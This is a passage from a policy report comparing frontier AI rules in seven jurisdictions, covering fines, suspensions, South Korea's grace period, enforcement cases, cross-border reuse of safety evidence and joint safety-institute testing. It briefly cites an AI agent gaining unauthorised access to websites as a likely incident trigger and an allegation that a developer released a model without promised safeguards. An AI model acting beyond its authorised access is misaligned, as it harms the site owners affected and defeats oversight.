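The conversions use rounded rates of 7 yuan, 5.6 reais and 90 rupees to the dollar. The won figure uses about 1,340 to the dollar, the rate implied by Korea JoongAng Daily's *Korea raises data breach fines to 10% of revenue*. At the weaker won rate that the International Trade Administration used earlier in 2026, the Korean fine would be just under $20,000. The EU limit used here is 3% of the developer's turnover, because that is much more than the alternative limit of 15 million euros.

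The Brazilian Senate's text caps fines at 50 million reais per infraction and, for companies, also at 2% of the group's revenue in Brazil. The lower limit applies, as in the country's data protection law. For a developer with $20 billion in revenue, 1% of it ($200 million) from Brazil, the maximum fine is $4 million. Once its Brazilian revenue passes about $446 million, the fixed cap applies and the maximum fine stops rising.

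China reserves its 10 million yuan fine for the most serious breaches of the amended Cybersecurity Law. The 2022 algorithm rules, on which the filing procedure is based, cap the fine for failing to file at only 100,000 yuan, about $14,000. The Cybersecurity Law also allows fines of up to 1 million yuan for the individuals responsible. In India, disobeying CERT-In is punishable by up to a year in prison.

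South Korea's fine is small and hard to incur. Shin & Kim's *National Assembly passes the AI Basic Act* (2024) lists three grounds for a fine: failing to tell users that a service runs on AI, failing to appoint a local representative when required, and disobeying an order after an investigation. Cooley adds refusing an inspection, but Future of Privacy Forum's list matches Shin & Kim's. None of the three lists includes a missing safety file. Before fining a developer for one, the ministry would have to investigate, order the developer to submit the file and wait for it to refuse.

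Since 11 September 2026, South Korea's privacy regulator has been able to fine companies up to 10% of revenue. According to Korea JoongAng Daily, qualifying cases include intentional or grossly negligent leaks affecting at least ten million people, repeated serious violations within three years, and breaches that follow a company's failure to obey a corrective order. A developer with $20 billion in revenue could therefore owe up to $2 billion for a huge data leak but only $22,400 for refusing to assess whether its model could help someone attack a power grid.

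Such a low fine gives the developer little reason to spend money on safety. Suppose it could save $5 million by skipping a set of tests and had a 10% chance of being caught. The fine would have to exceed $50 million for skipping the tests to lose money on average. The EU's maximum fine is 12 times that amount. To fine the developer more than $50 million, California would have to prove more than 50 separate violations, and South Korea more than 2,200.

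South Korea's privacy rules would be a good model for reforming its AI fine. The regulator can reduce a privacy fine by up to 40% if the company had invested in protection beforehand, and also by up to 40% if it detected a breach early, reported it promptly and contained it. A large AI fine with similar reductions would reward testing before release and honest incident reports.

### When a small fine can go with strong control

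Losing access to a market can cost far more than any of these fines. If the developer earned 1% of its revenue in South Korea, each day offline would cost it about $548,000, more than 24 times the maximum AI fine. A 30-day suspension would cost $16 million, not counting customers lost permanently to competitors.

China applies this kind of pressure by withholding a filing number. Under the Interim Measures, the CAC can also order an existing provider to correct a fault, and can order it to suspend the service if it refuses or the breach is serious.

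Brazil has taken the same approach under its data protection law. In July 2024 its data protection authority, ANPD, ordered Meta to stop using Brazilians' personal data to train generative AI or face a fine of 50,000 reais (about $8,900) a day. Meta withdrew its generative AI tools from Brazil while it negotiated. ANPD lifted the order at the end of August, after Meta agreed to give users more information and an easier way to object.

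Suspension has weaknesses, though. It doesn't hurt a developer that earns nothing in the country, and it cannot recall model weights that people have already downloaded. It may also harm users who depend on the service. If hospitals across South Korea used a developer's model, officials might hesitate to suspend it over a late safety file, and the developer would know that. A substantial fine is useful in such cases because officials can impose it without interrupting the service.

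Regulators also need a way to enforce their orders. China can have internet providers block a service that ignores an order to stop. In South Korea, the stated penalty for ignoring an order under the AI Basic Act is the same 30 million won. A foreign developer willing to pay that could carry on, unless the ministry found another legal power or persuaded app stores to help.

### South Korea's grace period

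The grace period on investigations and fines runs until at least 22 January 2027, but the duties already apply. Digital Today lists "national damage" among the exceptions to the grace period, along with deaths and human rights violations.

Accounts differ on whether the ministry can issue corrective orders during the grace period. Eichen writes that it can, while Shin & Kim include them among the measures it has deferred. The difference may be small in practice, because an order normally follows an investigation and the ministry is not opening many. It would matter if the ministry already had clear evidence of a violation, for example if a developer had publicly refused to submit a safety file.

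The deferral began as a concession to small companies. In October 2025, Asia Business Daily reported that South Korea's science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, told parliament that AI start-ups felt significant pressure over investigations and that he was considering a grace period. Hwang Jeonga, a Democratic Party member of parliament, had urged the government to relax the provisions on investigations and fines.

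That reason supports leniency towards a start-up that forgets to label an image, but it is a poor reason to defer enforcement of Article 32, which covers only models that take far more computing to train than a typical start-up can afford. The exceptions apply mostly when serious harm has already occurred, so for a year or more the ministry has in effect set aside its power to intervene before a frontier model causes harm.

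Supporters see the delay as good preparation. *AWS "한국 AI 기본법, 글로벌 규제의 참고 사례"* (심, 2026) reports that Frederico Costa, head of AI and data policy for Asia-Pacific at Amazon Web Services, called guidance before enforcement the right order and recommended Korea as an example to other countries. He argued that companies unsure of their duties tend to cut planned AI investment by about 20%. His employer would benefit from light enforcement, but unclear rules are a problem in Korea, where the notice on safety files was still a draft in August. The ministry could finish the notice and end the grace period for the largest models first.

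The AI Basic Act's grace period does not affect other laws, so it would not protect an AI developer that leaked its users' conversations. In June 2026, South Korea's privacy regulator fined the online retailer Coupang 624.6 billion won ($466.3 million) for leaking the personal data of 37.55 million people.

### Powers that officials have used

China has the longest record of enforcement against AI services. The CAC said it dealt with more than 3,500 AI products, including apps and agents, and removed over 960,000 pieces of illegal content in the first phase of a campaign against AI misuse that began in April 2025. The targets included services that had not filed and tools for making fake nude images. In 2024, a district office in Chongqing gave an AI writing website a warning and suspended its writing function for 15 days because it had produced banned content.

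China can also impose very large fines. In 2022 the CAC fined the ride-hailing company Didi about 8 billion yuan ($1.2 billion), mainly over its handling of personal data. But these cases concerned content, filing and data, so they do not show that the CAC would suspend a popular model because it could help with a cyberattack.

South Korea does not appear to have announced any order or fine under the AI Basic Act, though the ministry could have acted without publicity. The clearest action against a well-known model came in February 2025, before the Act took effect, when the privacy regulator announced a temporary suspension of new DeepSeek downloads over possible breaches of privacy law. Existing users could keep using the app, and downloads resumed that April.

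The EU's record since August 2026 is harder to assess because the Commission does not have to publish its requests for information, and it may have sent several that nobody outside the companies knows about. There is no confirmed fine or withdrawal of a general-purpose model under the AI Act. Even a quick investigation might not have produced a fine in the four months since the Commission's powers took effect.

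In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had violated California's SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards it had promised in its safety framework. OpenAI disputed this, and no penalty under the law has been confirmed. New York cannot enforce its frontier law until January 2027.

Officials in several of these places have acted faster under older laws on online content. In January 2026, after users of xAI's chatbot Grok made sexualised images of real people without their consent, California's attorney general ordered xAI to stop, India's IT ministry gave the social network X 72 hours to report on its response, and the European Commission opened an investigation under the Digital Services Act. The harm was easy to see, and existing laws covered it. A model's ability to help design a weapon is much harder to see, so officials may not know they have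 a reason to act unless they test the model or the developer tells them.

India can also block apps without an AI law. In June 2020 it used the Information Technology Act to block 59 Chinese apps, including TikTok, on national security grounds. It could try the same with a foreign chatbot it considered dangerous, although blocking access would not reveal what the model could do. No UAE regulator is confirmed to have acted against a developer over frontier risk.

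## Using one set of safety evidence in several countries

None of the seven jurisdictions accepts another's test results as sufficient under its own frontier AI rules. A developer can still reuse much of its work, because South Korean and EU officials both want to know whether a model can help with a cyberattack. It can reuse the least in China, where the filing test mainly measures the content of a model's output.

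### From an EU model report to five other countries

Suppose an American developer has sent the EU's AI Office a model report covering its evaluations, its safeguards and its reasons for accepting the remaining risk. The developer now wants to offer the same model in the five countries without publishing the weights.

| Country | What it can reuse | What it has to add | What it may have to withhold |
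|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | Risk assessment, capability tests, safeguards and incident plan | Compute total under Korean counting rules; risks to fundamental rights; ideally, safeguard tests in Korean | Working attack code and weapons details from the tests |
| China | Model description and version history | Nearly all the filing tests: question banks, refusal tests, keyword library and training-data samples; test accounts for officials | Weights, source code, security design, and cyber and weapons results |
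| Brazil (bill) | Model description, documented tests, remaining risks, and the training-data summary published under EU law | Comparison with the bill's banned and high-risk uses; energy measures; ideally, tests in Portuguese | Trade secrets, in anything made public |
| India | A summary for the voluntary transparency report | Risks in Indian conditions, such as local fraud, caste bias and misuse in Indian languages | Sensitive results, except in confidence to a regulator |
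| UAE | Safety and oversight material that supports the charter's principles | Certification for high-risk use of personal data in the DIFC; ideally, tests in Arabic | Security design, unless a host or buyer needs it |

The China row is partly hypothetical, since the leading American developers do not offer their chatbots in mainland China. A Chinese developer entering the EU market would have the opposite problem. It would have thousands of graded answers about politics and discrimination, but its filing would contain little about cyberattacks or loss of control.

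For India, the developer may have to build some of the tests itself. *India must be part of AI safety regulation talks* (Ayush, 2026) reports that Mayank Vatsa, a professor at IIT Jodhpur, said at an industry event in October that India had not produced a single AI safety benchmark. AI4Bharat and Josh Talks AI have launched Voice of India, a platform for testing AI across Indian languages, accents and dialects (Aryan, *IIT Madras-backed AI4Bharat, Josh Talks AI launch Voice of India platform*). But the platform assesses how well systems perform, and a model that understands Telugu perfectly might still help a fraudster who writes in it.

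A developer has reason to withhold material that is dangerous or classified. A transcript in which the model explains how to make a pathogen more dangerous is useful to a terrorist as well as an evaluator. Canada's AI safety institute recommends that evaluators disclose their aims and methods but withhold dangerous datasets and jailbreak techniques, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). Tests run with a government partner may also involve classified information.

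American export controls also limit what evidence developers can share, because they cover technical information as well as goods. A statement that the model completed 4% of attack tasks is unlikely to need a licence, but details of how to produce a dangerous pathogen could need one. Under China's Data Security Law, Chinese developers need official approval before giving data stored in China to foreign law enforcement bodies.

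The sensible solution is a core file with a short annex for each country. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) proposes something similar for safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough. It suggests templates with modules that a developer switches on for a particular jurisdiction. Officials also need to be able to check the results in the core file. *AI Sandboxes* (2026) suggests a portable evidence package with a manifest that links each test scenario to the records of what happened and to the claim the developer bases on it. The developer here would need to record the model version, the number of attempts, the tools the model had and how the testers scored its answers.

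### What repeated testing costs, and what it catches

Suppose a full set of dangerous-capability tests takes ten people six weeks, or 60 person-weeks. Running the full set separately for each of seven jurisdictions would take 420 person-weeks. If 70% of the work were common to all of them, the developer would need 60 person-weeks for the first and 18 for each of the other six, a total of 168. The 252 person-weeks saved could go to tests that nobody has yet run, which matters because specialists in biology or cyberattacks are scarce.

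Developers have an interest in reusing safety evidence across countries. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) predicts that they will not want to provide the same information repeatedly or undergo many evaluations that yield the same evidence.

But repeating tests also catches mistakes, which all seven regulators would share if they relied on one report. If one team has a 30% chance of missing a dangerous ability, two independent teams have a 9% chance of both missing it. Real teams use similar methods, so a second test helps less than this calculation suggests. It is still worth having for the most serious risks, but it isn't worth repeating a routine benchmark for each ministry.

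### Releases that companies delayed, changed or withheld

Most arguments about separate regimes make predictions about how companies will respond. These cases offer some evidence.

| Product | What happened | Law mainly involved |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT in Italy, 2023 | OpenAI withdrew it for about four weeks, then added age checks and privacy options | Data protection |
| Google's Bard, 2023 | It reached the EU about two months after its wide launch | Data protection |
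| Meta's multimodal Llama models, 2024 | Meta's licence excluded people and companies based in the EU | Meta cited unpredictable EU regulation |
| Meta's AI tools in Brazil, 2024 | Meta withdrew them while it negotiated | Data protection |
| Apple Intelligence, 2024–25 | It reached EU iPhones about five months after American ones | Digital competition |
| Anthropic's Fable 5, 2026 | Foreign users lost access in June; Indian access resumed on 1 July | US export controls |

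No company in the table held back a product because of a test for frontier risk. In the closest case, Fable 5, the developer's own government imposed the restriction.

### Whether EU rules spread

The legal scholar Anu Bradford coined the term "Brussels effect" in 2012. In her account, a company that wants access to the EU's large market may follow EU rules everywhere if making separate versions costs too much. Other governments may then copy the rules, partly because their own exporters already comply. Charlotte Siegmann and Markus Anderljung applied the idea to AI in 2022 and expected parts of the AI Act to have this effect.

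The argument works better for testing than for release. A developer trains a model once, so it would be wasteful to test it for cyberattack risks only for the EU. But the developer can easily vary filters, age checks and launch dates by country, or leave the EU out, as Meta did. EU rules may also have less influence on testing than they appear to, because several signatories of the EU Code had already promised at the 2024 Seoul summit to assess severe risks.

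Governments have copied only parts of the EU's AI Act. Vietnam passed an AI law in December 2025 that took effect on 1 March 2026. It sorts systems into three risk tiers and requires checks on high-risk ones before use, much like the EU's rules for products. The tiers depend mainly on a system's use and effects, so the law gives officials little authority over a powerful model that nobody has yet put to a high-risk use.

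Japan, by contrast, passed an AI Promotion Act in May 2025 that has no fines. The government can investigate harmful uses and issue guidance, and it expects companies to cooperate. Japan trades heavily with the EU, so the size of the EU market alone does not explain what Japan's parliament chose to copy.

Industry can also use EU rules to argue against stricter ones elsewhere. BSA, for example, cites the longer European deadlines in asking South Korea to relax its proposed 24-hour limit.

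### Whether developers head for the weakest rules

The opposite fear is that developers will launch wherever regulators require the least. As a remedy, Robert Trager and colleagues proposed in 2023 that an international body certify each country's oversight of AI, and that certified countries refuse imports that relied on AI from uncertified countries. A developer that moved to a country with weak rules would then lose its best customers.

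There is no well-documented case of a leading developer launching a new frontier model first in India, Brazil or the UAE to avoid rules elsewhere. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Go in India before other countries, in August 2025, but that was a cheaper subscription for a huge, price-sensitive market. Developers usually launch at home, where they have staff, customers and computing capacity. The UAE attracts data centres with energy and capital, but the United States attaches conditions to the American chips they use.

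A regulatory haven also matters less for a model with published weights. Wherever the developer publishes them, a user in Seoul can download them the same day, and Meta's licence could not physically stop Europeans from downloading its weights.

Weak rules seem to spread mainly when a delay in one place helps people elsewhere argue for their own, which can happen without any developer moving abroad. Lee reports that South Korea adopted a grace period on fines partly because businesses wanted more time and even the EU had faced delays. One Korean lawmaker had proposed waiting until January 2029, and in a December 2025 survey, 98% of 101 local AI start-ups said they were not ready.

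### What countries learn from one another

In 1932 the American judge Louis Brandeis wrote that a single state could serve as a laboratory, trying an experiment without risk to the rest of the country. Countries could learn from each other's AI laws in the same way. India's 2024 permission rule, for example, showed within two weeks how badly a licensing rule works without a legal basis or a defined test.

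The comparison is weaker for frontier risks, because a model tested badly in one country can do damage in another. Countries also need published results to learn from each other. China's CAC does not publish its test questions or disclose which models it rejects, and South Korea's safety files go only to the minister. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), a report co-led by Chinese and British academics for a Beijing-based international organisation, assessed 24 countries using public information. Fewer than 30% of them (at most seven) had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

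Separate regimes do allow useful comparisons where results are public. If more broken promises come to light under California's published frameworks than under South Korea's confidential files, legislators will have a good reason to prefer publication. But finding out will take several years of enforcement, and South Korea has not yet begun enforcing its rules.

### American trade pressure

Daniel Rangel and Lori Wallach argued in 2023 that technology companies use trade agreements to block other countries' privacy, competition and AI laws. One of their main concerns was clauses that restrict governments from demanding source code or algorithms, which officials may need to check a company's claims. In August 2025 President Trump openly threatened tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries whose digital taxes or rules he considered discriminatory.

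The evidence is strongest for taxes and platform rules. India abolished its 6% levy on online advertising in April 2025, during trade talks. South Korea's ruling party held back a platform competition bill during tariff negotiations, and in November 2025 the government promised that its digital laws would not discriminate against American companies or create unnecessary barriers.

The evidence that US pressure changes other countries' rules is much weaker for frontier AI. Brazil's AI bill had been in the Chamber of Deputies since March 2025 when Washington opened a trade investigation into the country that July, covering digital trade. The Brazilian government sent its companion bill five months later. India announced plans for an AI law in October 2026. South Korea's August draft would give developers less time to report an incident than California does. ITIF had recommended a grace period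 in South Korea before the government adopted one, but Korean start-ups wanted it too, so the grace period does not show that US pressure worked.

Pressure can still work without leaving a record, because a ministry is unlikely to announce that it dropped a clause to avoid a tariff. Evidence of such pressure could come from the declaration on secure AI supply chains that India, South Korea and the UAE signed with the United States and six other countries on 15 November. It proposes five areas of work, including "pro-innovation policy frameworks" and AI security (IANS, *India, Australia sign AI security declaration amid growing competition over advanced tech*, 2026). If the work on policy frameworks covers only how to remove rules, Rangel and Wallach's argument will look stronger.

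### What the safety institutes have tested together

The main channel for shared testing is the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which was called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes until its San Diego meeting in December 2025. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. Of China, South Korea, India, Brazil and the UAE, only South Korea is a member. Britain coordinates the network, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

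The network has published three joint tests. In the first, between October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes ran Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on benchmarks of school mathematics, reading comprehension and multilingual knowledge. Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* describes how the teams recorded choices such as the randomness and maximum length of the model's answers, then discussed how these affected the results. They also used two testing platforms. None of the three benchmarks measures a dangerous ability, but officials need to understand how testing choices affect results before they can compare scores.

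The second test examined how well models follow safety rules in different languages. Singapore, Japan and Britain led it, and South Korea took part, according to the Australian Department of Industry's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025).

The third test, in 2025, covered AI agents. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led the work on cybersecurity. For fraud and leaks, the institutes tested two models as agents in nine languages and used two others to judge their behaviour, with people checking afterwards. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) explains that the institutes focused mainly on learning how to run such tests rather than on the results. A regulator could therefore use the methods but should not clear a model based on the scores.

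The United States, where most of the leading developers are based, is not on the published lists of participants in the second and third tests. If American testers keep their own methods, their results will be harder to compare with British or Korean ones.

A country can take part in a joint exercise without being able to test models on its own. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, coded the role of every member in the three exercises and found that the institutes leading each one also ran the models. Kenya moved from annotating data to designing tasks on fraud and phishing, but there is no record of it running a model. Adan and colleagues say independent evaluation requires freedom of judgement, the means to run and repeat tests, and continuity. India failed the second condition when CERT-In lost access to Claude Mythos, regardless of its testers'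 skill.

In July 2026 the network met in Seoul and completed its first guidance document. According to UK AISI, the document covers how to choose benchmarks, bring out a model's full abilities, keep logs, and make settings and scoring comparable. It is the network's most useful product for a developer that must satisfy seven regulators, though following it is voluntary.

### ISO, the G7 and the United Nations

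The most portable document is a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, a standard from the international standards body ISO. An accredited auditor certifies a company's AI management system, and customers in many countries will recognise the certificate. It shows that the company has procedures for managing AI risks, but not that a particular model passed any test, so a well-run, certified company could still release a dangerous model.

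Under the G7's Hiroshima process, companies voluntarily answer a common questionnaire about how they manage the risks of advanced AI, and the OECD publishes the answers. The questionnaire launched in February 2025, and about 20 organisations, mostly from G7 countries, took part in the first round. Brazilian officials can read the answers for free, but the answers do not include the test records needed to verify them.

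All five countries belong to the UN. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a 40-member scientific panel on AI and an annual global dialogue on AI governance. The panel can summarise research for countries with few specialists, but neither can require a developer to submit a model for testing.

### China's new organisation and the US–China channel

On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to establish the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which China had proposed a year earlier. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) names Russia, Indonesia and Pakistan among the founders. Vietnam, which has borrowed from the EU's law, signed on 31 July, according to Fudan University (2026), so borrowing from that law does not prevent a country from joining China's organisation.

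RCC, a communications body of mainly post-Soviet states, says WAICO's main functions include harmonising technical standards and making systems interoperable. WAICO does not appear to have published any standard or joint test. It could be valuable if it brought Chinese testers together with countries outside the safety-institute network. But if it spread China's filing standard unchanged, its members would get a detailed test of political content that hardly covers frontier risks.

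The United States and China agreed in September to set up an AI safety channel, CBS News reported in *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two governments were setting up a direct line for warnings about serious incidents and expected to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. The Russian state outlet Sputnik reported his remarks in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026).

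Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that one likely trigger for a warning would be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites in either country. Both governments would first need to require their major AI companies to report serious incidents. This is an obstacle because an intrusion like the Medicare breach would probably not have been reportable under California's law or China's cyber measures, so officials might have had nothing to pass on.

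Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. They promised more cooperation on AI but announced no major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. On the same day, Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI (EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). So far the dialogue has produced no published testing method. It also excludes other countries. Ayush reports that Sudeep Shrivastava, chief operating officer of the IndiaAI Mission, has called for India and others to take part in such consultations.

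### Accepting another country's results

The existing provisions for recognition do not extend to foreign evidence on frontier models. The EU's AI Act allows testing bodies in countries that have an agreement with the EU to assess high-risk systems, but not general-purpose models. California can accept incident reports made under equivalent federal rules, but not under foreign ones. The DIFC's draft protocol on foreign credentials covers only personal data. The closest working example comes from the private sector, where G42 relies on other companies' tests of comparable models.

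Drug regulation is a better precedent. The EU and the United States accept each other's inspections of drug factories, but each still decides which drugs to approve. AI regulators could likewise accept another country's test results while deciding for themselves whether to allow a model's release.

Separate agreements would be slow to negotiate. If each of the seven jurisdictions had to decide whether to accept results from each of the other six, that would require 42 decisions. With a common evidence format, each would need to publish only one list of what it accepts and what it wants added.

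South Korea could go first, because its notice on safety files was still a draft in August. The ministry could add a clause accepting an EU model report for the risk assessment if the developer supplies the full text, confirms that it covers the version on sale in South Korea, and adds Korean-language tests of the safeguards. The minister would keep the right to ask for more. The developer would save weeks of work, and the ministry would receive a more detailed file than Article 32 now guarantees.
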